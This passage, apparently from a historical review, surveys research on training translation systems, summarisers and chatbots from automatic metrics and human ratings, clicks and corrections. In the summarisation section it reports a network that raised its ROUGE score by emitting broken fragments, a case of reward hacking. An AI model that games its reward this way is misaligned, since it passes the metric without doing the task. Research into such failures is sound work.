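Here xₛ is a source sentence, yₛ its reference and y a possible translation. The loss Δ is low for good translations. Shen and colleagues mostly used the negative of the sentence's BLEU score. The risk R is the expected loss when the network samples a translation according to its probabilities. In their example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. If it shifts probability toward the best candidate, giving the three 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk falls to −0.83.

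No computer can add up the loss over every possible translation, so the method draws up to 100 candidates and includes the reference among them. It then replaces their probabilities with flatter ones:

Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α.

With α at 0.005, the value that worked best, a candidate a million times as probable as another counts only 7% more. Without this step, the one or two most probable candidates would outweigh all the others, leaving little to compare. Training then amounts to REINFORCE with the weighted average score of the set as the baseline.

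The method raised BLEU over imitation by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-English test sets, and by about 1.5 points for English-French and English-German. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese-English gains were larger because the data had four references per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese differs more from English than French or German does.

Two people also compared translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. Both preferred the new system for a little over half the sentences and the old one for about a quarter. The test was small, but it suggests that the large rise in BLEU reflected a real improvement, at least for a system that still made obvious mistakes. In one example, the imitation-trained network called a US Senate policy assistant "chinese" and left out that there were two of them, while the network trained on BLEU got both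 details right.

The choice of metric mattered here too. Training on translation edit rate, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the reference, slightly lowered BLEU. Training on BLEU produced the best edit rate.

### Higher scores without better text

Wu and colleagues added a reinforcement step to Google's much stronger translator. They trained it by imitation for about six days, then for around three more days to raise its GLEU score. For each source sentence, the baseline was the average score of 15 sampled translations. They kept a small amount of imitation in the training goal to make learning more stable.

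The reinforcement step raised the average BLEU score for English-French from 38.95 to 39.92. For English-German, the score fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the data used to monitor training. Part of the French gain came from translating whole sentences instead of skipping parts, and a simpler change could achieve much of the same improvement. When Wu and colleagues adjusted the search to favour longer and more complete translations, the gain from reinforcement on their development data shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8.

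People then rated 500 English-French translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The system used for this test combined eight networks.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the human rating did not improve. Wu and colleagues suggest that 500 sentences may be too few, that the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They doubted the step enough to leave it out of their experiments on Google's own, far larger data.

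Their result is compatible with the small human test by Shen and colleagues, whose system started from a lower BLEU score and gained several times as many points. When a system drops or repeats words, fixing those errors brings its output closer to the reference and also helps the reader. A system that makes few such errors can gain points by choosing the reference's wording over an equally good alternative, which doesn't help the reader. Researchers later disputed whether the reward mattered at all in such experiments.

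In summarisation, training on a metric made the text worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network on news articles in three ways: by imitation, by reinforcement with ROUGE-L as the reward, and by a mixture of the two. In the reinforcement step, the network produced one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. The second summary's score was the baseline, so the sampled summary became more likely only if it scored higher.

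For 100 articles, five raters then scored each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network with the highest ROUGE score wrote the summaries that raters found least readable and least relevant. A typical one, about the racing driver Jenson Button, starts well but breaks up into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42 for imitation and 44 for the mixture. The fragments share words with the reference, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether sentences are complete. The network had learned to raise its score without doing the task, like the robot hand that only seemed to hold its object.

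*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test amplifies its flaws, because the network may lose some of what it learned about language by imitation as it raises its score. Combining the ROUGE reward with imitation worked better because the imitation objective kept making broken sentences less probable. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose, but it keeps the model close to its own earlier behaviour rather than to a set of references.

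Another remedy is to improve the metric. BLEURT, for example, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, so it can recognise a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), training with BLEURT as the reward lowered BLEU in three of four language pairs, by as much as 8 points for Japanese-English, but human judges found that the translations left out less of the meaning. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used minimum risk training to search for weaknesses in learned metrics, and found sentences that BLEURT scores highly whatever the reference.

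### The metric as a simulated user

All these methods need a reference for every training sentence. A company whose users rate translations has ratings but no references, and researchers wanted to know whether a system could learn from ratings alone. Testing this with real people would have been slow and expensive, so they used BLEU to simulate the ratings. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016), the learner receives a score for each translation but never sees the reference used to compute it. The score stands in for the rating of a user who wants the system to suit their own texts.

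Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, set out the procedure as a loop.

1. The system receives a sentence x.
2. It draws one translation ỹ according to its current probabilities.
3. It receives the loss Δ(ỹ) for that translation, in this case 1 minus the BLEU score.
4. It updates its weights and moves on to the next sentence.

At the end, the researchers keep the version of the weights that did best on separate test sentences. The update is

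w ← w − γ Δ(ỹ) [φ(x, ỹ) − E φ(x, y)].

The vector φ describes a translation by its features, such as the phrases it uses. E φ is the average of φ over the translations the system might have drawn, and γ is the step size. The bracket is the direction that would make ỹ more likely, so the system moves away from every translation that isn't perfect, and moves further from worse ones. The update is REINFORCE without a baseline, with losses in place of rewards.

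A second version learns from comparisons. It draws one translation from the model and another from a reversed model, which favours translations that are unlikely under the first. The system changes its weights only if the simulated user prefers the second translation.

The researchers started with a phrase-based French-English system trained on debates of the European Parliament and adapted it to news commentary. Learning from scores raised its BLEU score from 26.5 to 26.7, and learning from comparisons raised it to 27.3. A system trained on news references scored 28.3. Learning from comparisons also took 115,000 rounds instead of 370,000, because the individual updates varied less.

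In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017), Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler repeated the experiment with a neural translator and used GLEU for the simulated ratings. The table shows BLEU scores on the new and old kinds of text for a model that builds words from smaller pieces.

| Feedback on news commentary | News commentary | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 31.8 |
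| Scores, no baseline | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Scores, with average past score as baseline | 31.3 | 29.9 |
| Comparisons (better or worse) | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Full references | 33.3 | 27.1 |

With the baseline, simulated ratings produced two-thirds of the improvement that references did, and the translator lost less of its ability on parliamentary text. The gain on TED talk transcripts was 5.9 points. The baseline helped because GLEU, like the ratings in the station chatbot example, is never negative.

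Comparisons had worked best for the phrase-based system, but they worked worst for the neural system and brought no significant gain on TED talks. One likely reason is that the two translations in each comparison were often very similar, so the system could learn little from them. A neural translator that picks every word from a reversed model produces gibberish, so Kreutzer and colleagues used the reversed model at only one random position in the second translation. Training on comparisons also stopped much earlier, after 14,000 rounds instead of 755,000.

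Those 755,000 rounds covered only about 40,000 different sentences, so the simulated user judged roughly 19 translations of each, more than most real users would have the patience to judge.

### Raters who are coarse, variable or biased

A simulated user who reports the exact BLEU score is also far more precise than a person. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber treated a sentence's BLEU score s, between 0 and 1, as an ideal expert's rating, then distorted it to make it more like a human rating before giving it to the learner.

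Coarse raters round s to the nearest of g + 1 evenly spaced grades. Variable raters give a random rating centred on s. To make the spread realistic, Nguyen and colleagues based it on 7,200 translations that several people had each rated from 0 to 100. People agreed about very good and very bad translations, but one with an average rating of 50 could easily get ratings from 20 to 80. Biased raters give s raised to the power ρ, which makes them harsh if ρ is above 1 and generous if it is below 1.

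The learner was a neural translator with a second network, the critic, that predicted the final rating from the words written so far. Training subtracted this prediction from the actual rating, so each word had its own baseline. With undistorted scores, one pass through about 165,000 sentences raised the average BLEU score of the sampled translations by 2.8 points for German-English and 1.1 for Chinese-English. The table shows how each distortion changed these gains and what rating a translation with a true score of 0.35 would get.

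| Rater | Rating for a true score of 0.35 | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse, six grades | 0.4 | None |
| Coarse, two grades | 0 | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| Variable, a fifth of the human variance | Usually 0.25 to 0.45 | None |
| Variable, human level | Usually 0.13 to 0.57 | About 30% smaller |
| Generous (ρ = 0.25) | 0.77 | None for Chinese, 7% smaller for German |
| Very harsh (ρ = 4) | 0.015 | Up to 35% smaller |

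Variability did the most harm overall. Extreme harshness was just as damaging for Chinese-English, but milder bias preserved at least 90% of the gain in most cases. A biased rater still ranks translations correctly, and the critic can learn to expect low or high ratings. A variable rater may rate a bad translation above a good one, and with only one rating per translation, the system can't detect this random error. The errors average out over many ratings, so the system still improved.

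Nguyen and colleagues call their algorithm robust, while Kreutzer and colleagues, in their 2020 overview, cite the same experiment to show how badly translation systems cope with human-level noise. With that noise, the system loses almost a third of its gain but keeps the rest, so both descriptions fit. A more serious reservation is that over 95% of the sentences in the feedback stage had already appeared, with reference translations, in the first stage of training, so the gains in the table partly measure how well ratings help a system use what it has seen before. On new sentences, undistorted ratings improved BLEU by 1.8 points for German-English and 0.9 for Chinese-English.

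Simulation worked well for comparing learning methods because researchers could repeat an experiment with the same simulated user, change one thing at a time, and rule out methods that failed even with perfect ratings. The experiments showed that a single number per translation is enough to improve a neural translator that already works fairly well, and that subtracting a baseline from that number clearly helps.

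The experiments could not establish that the translations got better for readers. The reward and the test both measured overlap with a reference, so a system could score well on both without improving the text for readers, as Paulus and colleagues' summariser did. The distortions also did not cover every kind of human error. Nguyen and colleagues added noise that depended only on a translation's score, and they acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the sentence as well. For example, a user who can't read the source language may give five stars to a fluent translation with the wrong date, and many other users may make the same mistake.

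Simulated users also rated every translation, including the odd ones that a system samples while exploring, and the system learned from each rating immediately. Real users might not accept these conditions. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that companies normally show only the translation their system scores highest, and that updating a live system directly from ratings is risky because some ratings may be malicious or misleading. Real ratings can also be much noisier than simulated ones, as researchers found when they tried to learn from eBay users' star ratings of translations.

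## 2014 to 2020: Translation systems trained on real users' ratings, clicks and corrections

Many professional translators correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, and each correction produces a translation that a skilled person has checked. But Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie wrote in *Learning from Post-Editing* (2014) that corrections could take weeks or months to enter a system's training data. A translator could therefore expect to correct the same wrong term repeatedly within one manual.

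### Learning from each correction

Denkowski and colleagues built a phrase-based system that learned from each corrected sentence before it translated the next one. It made three changes.

1. It adjusted the weights that rank candidate translations. From its list of best candidates, it picked one that it ranked highly and that was close to the correction, and another that it also ranked highly but that was far from the correction. It then moved the weights towards the features of the good candidate and away from those of the bad one.
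2. It matched the words of the source sentence with those of the correction and added the resulting phrase pairs to its table.
3. It added the corrected sentence to a language model of the target language, which helps the system choose fluent wordings.

On two sets of TED talks translated from Spanish to English, the three changes together raised BLEU from 32.7 to 35.2 on one set and from 29.7 to 31.3 on the other. The new phrase pairs alone raised the scores to 34.2 and 30.7, and the other two changes had little effect by themselves. In one talk, the system learned to translate "Zona Cero" as "Ground Zero", where the original system had left the phrase in Spanish. The gain on news, which was closer to the training data, was only 0.8 points.

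In these tests, ordinary reference translations stood in for the corrections. Denkowski and colleagues also ran one test with real post-edits of a similar system's English-Spanish news translations. BLEU rose by 1.3 points, compared with 0.6 when they used independent references for the same sentences. A post-editor usually keeps the machine's wording where it is acceptable, so most of the changes correct mistakes. An independent translator may word the whole sentence differently, so the system receives many "corrections" of phrases that were fine.

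In *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) had 32 professional translators work in two ways. In post-editing, they corrected the system's finished draft. In interactive translation, the system revised its suggestion for the rest of the sentence as they typed. Post-editing was faster, taking 46 seconds per sentence rather than 55 for French-English, and 52 rather than 63 for English-German. Judges preferred the interactive translations for French-English but showed no significant preference for English-German.

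The researchers then adjusted the system's weights to fit the corrections. Translators had seen up to five sentences per screen, so the system learned from the first three and the researchers tested it on the last two. They measured the edits needed to turn its new output into the translators' versions, as a percentage of the length. In interactive translation, this edit rate fell from 28.3% to 26.4% for French-English and from 44.1% to 42.4% for English-German. With post-edits, the English-German rate fell by only 0.7 points.

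Green and colleagues concluded that a system learns more from interactive translation than from post-edits, but the comparison was uneven because they also added about 850 new features for interactive translation only, derived from records of how translators built up each sentence. Without those features, training on interactive translations lowered the English-German edit rate by less than 0.1 points, so post-edits were the better training data for that language pair.

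Here too, BLEU was a poor guide to quality. The English-German system's BLEU score against independent references fell from 23.1 to 21.7, even though its output was now closer to what translators wanted. In a French medical text, the reference for "une ligne de chimiothérapie antérieure" was "previous chemotherapy treatment". The retrained system wrote "one line of chemotherapy before", which exactly matched two translators' versions but shared few words with the reference.

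### Marking the wrong words

Clicking on a wrong word takes less effort than correcting it. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared the two methods with ten students, most of them studying translation. Working on English-German machine translations of TED talks, each student corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

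Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Yet a marking, unlike a whole-sentence rating, still separates the bad words from the good ones. If ŷ is the machine's translation, training on markings maximises

Σ δₜ log p(ŷₜ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁),

where δₜ is 0.5 for a word that the student left unmarked and −0.5 for a marked one. For example, the system translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald", with a word for "thick" that suits a book but not a forest. If a student marks "dicker", training makes that word less likely in this position and the other four words more likely. The system still has to discover for itself that the right word is "dichter".

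The student who corrected this sentence fixed "dicker", but also replaced "Es war" with "Es handelte sich um", a longer phrase that means much the same. Such over-editing was common. Students left 26% of the sentences unmarked when they were marking, but only 0.3% unchanged when they were correcting. Corrections could also miss mistakes, such as the name of a piece of software, "cadnano", which the system had changed to "Caboano". Students could not use markings to show that a word was missing or that the word order was wrong.

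Students agreed with one another less about markings than about corrections. The researchers reduced each annotation to the share of words that a student marked or changed, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections.

Researchers took a recurrent translator trained on general text and adapted it with about 1,000 corrected or marked sentences. The system learned about equally well from corrections and markings.

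| Training data | Edit rate against references (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 58.6 | 23.9 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 |
| Markings | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| Random markings | 58.1 | 24.1 |
| One score per sentence, from the share of marked words | 57.6 | 24.5 |

Making a fifth of the corrections took the students about as much work as making all the markings, so marking was the better use of their time. Giving every word in a sentence the same weight, based on how many words the student had marked, worked almost as well as using the markings themselves. Even random markings helped a little, probably because the system was training on text from TED talks.

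Three bilingual raters then compared samples of the new translations with the original system's. They judged 43% of the translations better and 36% worse after the system was trained on markings, and 49% better and 35% worse after it was trained on corrections. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that marking takes several orders of magnitude less effort than correcting, which overstates their own finding that it took a fifth of the time and a twentieth of the clicks and keystrokes. Given a choice, the students marked 62% of the sentences, but six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting.

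### Learning from a log in which nothing was explored

Ordinary users of a shopping site or translation app aren't paid to improve translations, as professional translators and students are, but there are far more of them, and a company can record how they react. It usually logs these reactions and trains its system on them later. Lawrence (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, gives two reasons for this besides the risk of malicious ratings: learning during use would slow the service down, and companies want to test a new version before users see it.

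A log contains ratings only for translations that the old system showed. If that system had sometimes picked translations at random, researchers could correct for this gap by giving more weight to ratings of translations it rarely showed. A translation shown one time in ten would count ten times as much as one that was always shown. But companies normally show only the system's top-ranked translation, so no weighting can recover what users would have thought of the alternatives.

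Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, showed that a system can still learn from such a log. The obvious objective is to make highly rated translations more probable. If the log contains n translations yₜ of sentences xₜ, with rewards rₜ between 0 and 1, this means maximising

V = (1/n) Σ rₜ π(yₜ | xₜ).

Since no reward is negative, this objective has a useless solution, which is to give every translation in the log a probability of 1. Lawrence and colleagues therefore divided by the total probability of the logged translations:

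V_R = Σ rₜ π(yₜ | xₜ) / Σ π(yₜ | xₜ).

Suppose the log contains translations of two different sentences, one with a reward of 0.9 and the other with a reward of 0.1. The table shows how each objective changes as the system makes the low-reward translation less probable.

| Probability of the good translation | Probability of the bad translation | V | V_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
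| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

Avoiding the bad translation lowers V but raises V_R. This is because the new objective is a weighted average of the rewards, and a bad translation lowers that average.

But reweighting creates another problem. If a third logged translation has a reward of 0.8, giving probability to both it and the best one lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.85. The system therefore gains by avoiding a good translation just because users rated the translation of another sentence slightly higher. In the extreme case, it would learn only from the highest-rated entries in the log and have no guidance on how to translate the other sentences.

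To counter this, Lawrence and colleagues trained a reward model on the log and used it to score translations that the log did not contain. Their combined objective is

(1/n) Σ [(rₜ − r̂ₜ) π̄(yₜ | xₜ) + Σ_y r̂(xₜ, y) π(y | xₜ)].

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and π̄ is the reweighted probability from V_R. The first part uses the real rating to correct the predicted reward for the translation that users saw. The second part favors any translation with a high predicted reward. Another version multiplies the predictions by a factor chosen to reduce random variation.

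They tested these objectives by adapting phrase-based systems to new kinds of text, with BLEU in place of users' ratings.

| Training | TED talks, German-English | News, French-English |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Reweighted objective | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| With predicted rewards | 24.2 | 26.3 |
| With scaled predictions | 24.8 | 26.4 |
| References | 25.6 | 28.1 |

On the talks, the best objective achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement that reference translations did. The reward model was useful even though its predictions for individual translations of the talks were off by 15 BLEU points on average, perhaps because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out.

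Lawrence and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a log of randomly drawn translations, with mostly similar results. They suggest that the variety of sentences in an ordinary log takes the place of deliberate exploration. A system that always shows its best translation will still translate the same word differently in different sentences, so the ratings can help identify which choice suits which context. This argument depends on the ratings reflecting translation quality. BLEU scores do so by construction, at least when the test also uses BLEU.

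### eBay's star ratings

The first trial with real users did not meet that condition. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish for its shoppers, who could move the mouse over a title to see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, collected 148,000 of these ratings for 69,412 titles. Half of the titles averaged five stars.

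To check the ratings, three bilingual annotators gave 1,000 of the titles their own star ratings. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with only 42% of them. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones.

The shoppers may sometimes have been right. The three annotators who gave stars hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One product title listed three bean varieties: yellow Berggold, Purple King and green Top Crop. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the purple variety to the green one. Shoppers gave it one star, and a gardener could reasonably complain that two of the three names were wrong, but the annotators gave it an average of 4.7.

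Kreutzer and colleagues also point out that the stars appeared next to a picture of the product, and that shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or their experience with eBay rather than the translation. Many product titles were strings of keywords, such as "Universal 4in1 Dual USB Car Charger Adapter", and it is hard to define a good translation of such a string.

The researchers tried to improve a neural translator that had not been trained on product titles. They used the objectives of Lawrence and colleagues, and as a control they shuffled the star ratings so that each translation got another's rating. They also ignored the ratings and trained the translator on the logged translations as if they were references, using imitation alone or combined with minimum risk training.

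| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Reweighted objective, real stars | 28.19 |
| Reweighted objective, shuffled stars | 28.19 |
| Real stars and predicted rewards | 28.41 |
| Imitation of all logged translations | 31.98 |
| Imitation and minimum risk training, all logged translations | 34.47 |
| The same, only translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| The same, a random selection of equal size | 34.16 |

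Users' real star ratings worked no better in training than shuffled ones. Training on the logged translations raised BLEU by about six points, but selecting only those with five stars worked no better than using all of them, and its small advantage over a random selection was not statistically significant. The improvement came from the output of eBay's own translation system, from which the new system learned how product titles usually look in Spanish.

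A reward model did not make the star ratings useful, because it could learn little from them. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with new star ratings, compared with 0.88 for the same kind of model trained to predict BLEU scores. Training the translation system against the star-rating model raised the predicted reward, but the model greatly overrated translations with serious mistakes.

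The learning methods worked when the researchers replaced the star ratings with BLEU scores in a simulation on product titles. The reweighted objective reached 30.2 and the version with predicted rewards reached 31.1, while shuffled scores again brought no improvement. The failure therefore came mainly from the ratings, not from learning from a log.

### Search words as a reward

eBay's search function supplied a more useful signal. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers recorded it together with the original query. They discarded 85% of these records, mainly to reduce the effect of bad query translations and irrelevant search results, and kept 164,065.

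Suppose a shopper searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicks on a product whose translated title calls it a "cerradura", which more often means a door lock. The click suggests that the product was relevant, and the query contains the word the shopper would have used for it. The researchers therefore rewarded words in a translated title that matched the query, allowing for small spelling differences. Like an error marking, this reward applies to individual words, but shoppers provide it without being asked to judge anything.

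The researchers measured success by query recall, the percentage of the query's words that appear in the translated title. The bicycle title scores 50% because it contains "bicicleta" but not "candado".

| System | Query recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original translator | 46.0 | 28.4 |
| Trained on the logged translations alone | 63.2 | 34.4 |
| Trained on the logged translations and query words | 68.1 | 34.5 |

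Query recall rose from 46 to 68, but most of that increase again came from the logged translations. The query words added about five points and brought recall above the 65.3 of eBay's own logged translations. They hardly changed BLEU but reduced the number of edits needed to match the references.

The reward was also so narrow that Kreutzer and colleagues had to combine it with imitation to keep the translator from learning to produce only query words. Even then, the translator made new mistakes. In a title for make-up brushes, it correctly adopted "brochas" from shoppers' queries, but it translated "foundation", the cosmetic, as "fundación", a charitable institution. The experiment shows that people's ordinary behaviour can contain information about wording that their explicit ratings lack, but it didn't measure whether shoppers found products more easily or were happier with the titles.

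### A reward model from 800 translations

After the eBay trial, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) at Heidelberg University asked, in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, whether more careful judgements would work better. They translated 400 German sentences from TED talks into English with each of two systems, one trained on general text and the other adapted to talks. Sixteen students who knew both languages rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw the same translations in pairs and chose the better one or declared no preference.

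The researchers then trained two neural reward models, which took a German sentence and its translation as input and produced a score. One was trained to predict the average rating, adjusted for how strict or generous each rater was. The other was trained on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. In the second stage, the general translator produced five translations of each new sentence, the reward model scored them, and REINFORCE made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training a reward model on human judgements and then using it for reinforcement learning are the two main stages of RLHF, applied here to text.

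For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with judgements simulated by BLEU. They also trained the translator directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model.

| Training | BLEU with human judgements | BLEU with simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Directly on the 800 ratings | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
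| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |

All the improvements over the original translator were statistically significant. The reward models did better than direct training because they could score translations that no student had seen, but they were not very accurate. On new translations, the predicted rewards correlated with closeness to the references at 0.22 for the model trained on human ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons.

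It is less clear how much of the gain came from the students' ratings. Eight hundred translations are too few to train such a network, so the researchers added 90,000 translations of other texts with BLEU scores and drew about 80% of the training examples from these. They report no result for a reward model trained on the BLEU scores alone, and the two columns of the table are so similar that the added data may account for much of the gain. Direct training avoids this problem, but some of the half-point gain may have come from exposure to the translations rather than from their ratings, as it did at eBay, because half of the rated translations came from the system adapted to talks and the study did not test shuffled ratings.

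The evaluation used only automatic metrics, and nobody read the new translations to compare them with the old ones. Still, a small number of judgements from people who understood the task led to an improvement, while 148,000 ratings from eBay shoppers did not.

### Are ratings better than comparisons?

The Heidelberg study is the main source for the claim that people rate translations more reliably than they compare them. The evidence for it depends heavily on which judgements one counts. The table shows agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

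| Judgements included | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, adjusted for strict and generous raters | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Only the less disputed translations or pairs | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Without filtering, agreement was practically the same for ratings and comparisons. It was clearly higher for ratings only after the researchers removed people who had often contradicted themselves on repeated items. They used a different cut-off for each group, which left 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14 people who made comparisons. When they instead kept everyone and removed the most disputed items, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues give only the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 and present the question as settled. They also wrongly attribute the 0.39 to the removal of disputed pairs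 rather than inconsistent people.

Other results from the study slightly favour comparisons. People who made comparisons agreed with their own earlier answers more often (an alpha of 0.51, compared with 0.40 for ratings), though the difference was not statistically significant. They also found their task a little easier, at 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), compared with 4.8 for ratings. However, comparisons produced no more agreement between people than ratings did, even though the researchers had selected pairs that differed as much as possible by an automatic measure of quality, which should have made comparisons easier.

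Ratings led to a better reward model and a better translator than comparisons did, but human reliability can't fully explain this, because the same gap appeared when BLEU supplied the judgements. Part of the cause may be how the researchers simulated comparisons. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn two BLEU scores between 0 and 1 into a preference, so scores of 0.5 and 0.3 became a preference of only 55% to 45%. A model trained on such weak preferences learns little about which translation is better, whereas a model trained on ratings learns from the scores themselves.

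By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) reports that in early experiments people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. In tests with artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores, so the researchers lost little by using them. The paper gives no figures on the consistency of ratings, and the researchers often disagreed in their own comparisons. When two of them chose the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

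The two reports may not conflict. Rating on a five-point scale requires much coarser distinctions than giving a precise number. Raters can also check a translation against its source, while some of the OpenAI tasks, such as continuing a story in a positive tone, had no such standard. Neither study shows that one kind of judgement is more reliable in general.

The choice between ratings and comparisons also depends on who is judging. The Heidelberg researchers could adjust for a strict rater because each student rated many translations. If a shopper rates only one translated title and gives it three stars, the company can't tell whether the shopper is strict or the translation is bad. A comparison needs no such adjustment, but the company would have to show the shopper a second translation that its system ranks lower.

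## 2016 to 2019: Chatbots that learned from the people they talked to

A chatbot's reply, unlike a translation, has no source text to check it against. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, point out that "Yes, I love seafood!" and "Yuck, fish is gross" can both be valid replies to the same message. The two replies mean opposite things and have no words in common, so if one were the reference answer, the other would get a low score for word overlap.

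NJFun and similar systems avoided this problem because a computer could check whether they had completed a task. *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) says that rewards are easy to define for such tasks but much harder to define for open-ended conversation. Researchers who wanted to train a general chatbot with reinforcement learning had to write a reward themselves or get one from the people it talked to.

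### Rewards written by hand

Chatbots trained only by imitation tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know". Li, Monroe and colleagues explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) that such replies are common in the training data and fit nearly any message. Suppose people answer a question in 194 specific ways, each 0.5% of the time, and say "I don't know" the remaining 3% of the time. "I don't know" is then the most probable single reply, even though people say something else 97% of the time.

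Li and colleagues wrote a reward with three parts.

- Ease of answering (r₁) is high if the reply is unlikely to provoke one of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea". An imitation-trained model supplies the probabilities.
- Information flow (r₂) is −log cos(h, h′), where h and h′ are the network's numerical summaries of a speaker's last two turns. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the reward is 0.11, and if it is 0.3, the reward is 1.20.
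- Coherence (r₃) is high if the reply is probable given the conversation so far, and if the previous message is also probable given the reply. "I don't know" does badly on the second test because it could follow almost any message.

The total reward is 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃. The researchers first trained the bot to imitate film subtitles, then trained it for coherence alone. Two copies of it then talked to each other for up to five turns, and a policy-gradient rule like REINFORCE made the turns of high-reward conversations more likely. Crowd workers compared the result with the version trained only for coherence.

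| What the judges compared | New bot better | Old bot better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The new bot held better conversations than the old one, though its individual replies were hardly better. BLEU would have ranked the old bot higher, at 1.44 against 1.28. Both scores are far below the 20 to 40 points usual in translation, because a good reply seldom resembles the single reference reply it is compared with.

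The reward also failed to prevent some repetition. In one conversation, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age, and always answered "Daniel" and "Twelve". The information reward compared each turn only with the same speaker's previous turn, so it did not penalize longer cycles. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

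### Asking for a rating only when unsure

People don't want to rate every conversation, and their ratings aren't always right. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) addressed both problems in a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. The system earned 20 points for a successful call and lost one point for each turn, whether or not the call succeeded. A six-turn call was worth 14 points if the caller had found what they wanted and −6 if they hadn't.

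Outside an experiment, the system has no record of what a caller wants, so Su and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate whether each call had succeeded. After a call, a recurrent network compressed the call's record into 64 numbers. The reward model, a Gaussian process, compared these with earlier calls that callers had rated, and its predictions were less certain when there were few similar calls. If the estimated probability of success was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller whether they had found all the information they were looking for. Otherwise it used the prediction as the reward. The model also allowed for mistaken ratings, so one surprising answer didn't outweigh many similar calls.

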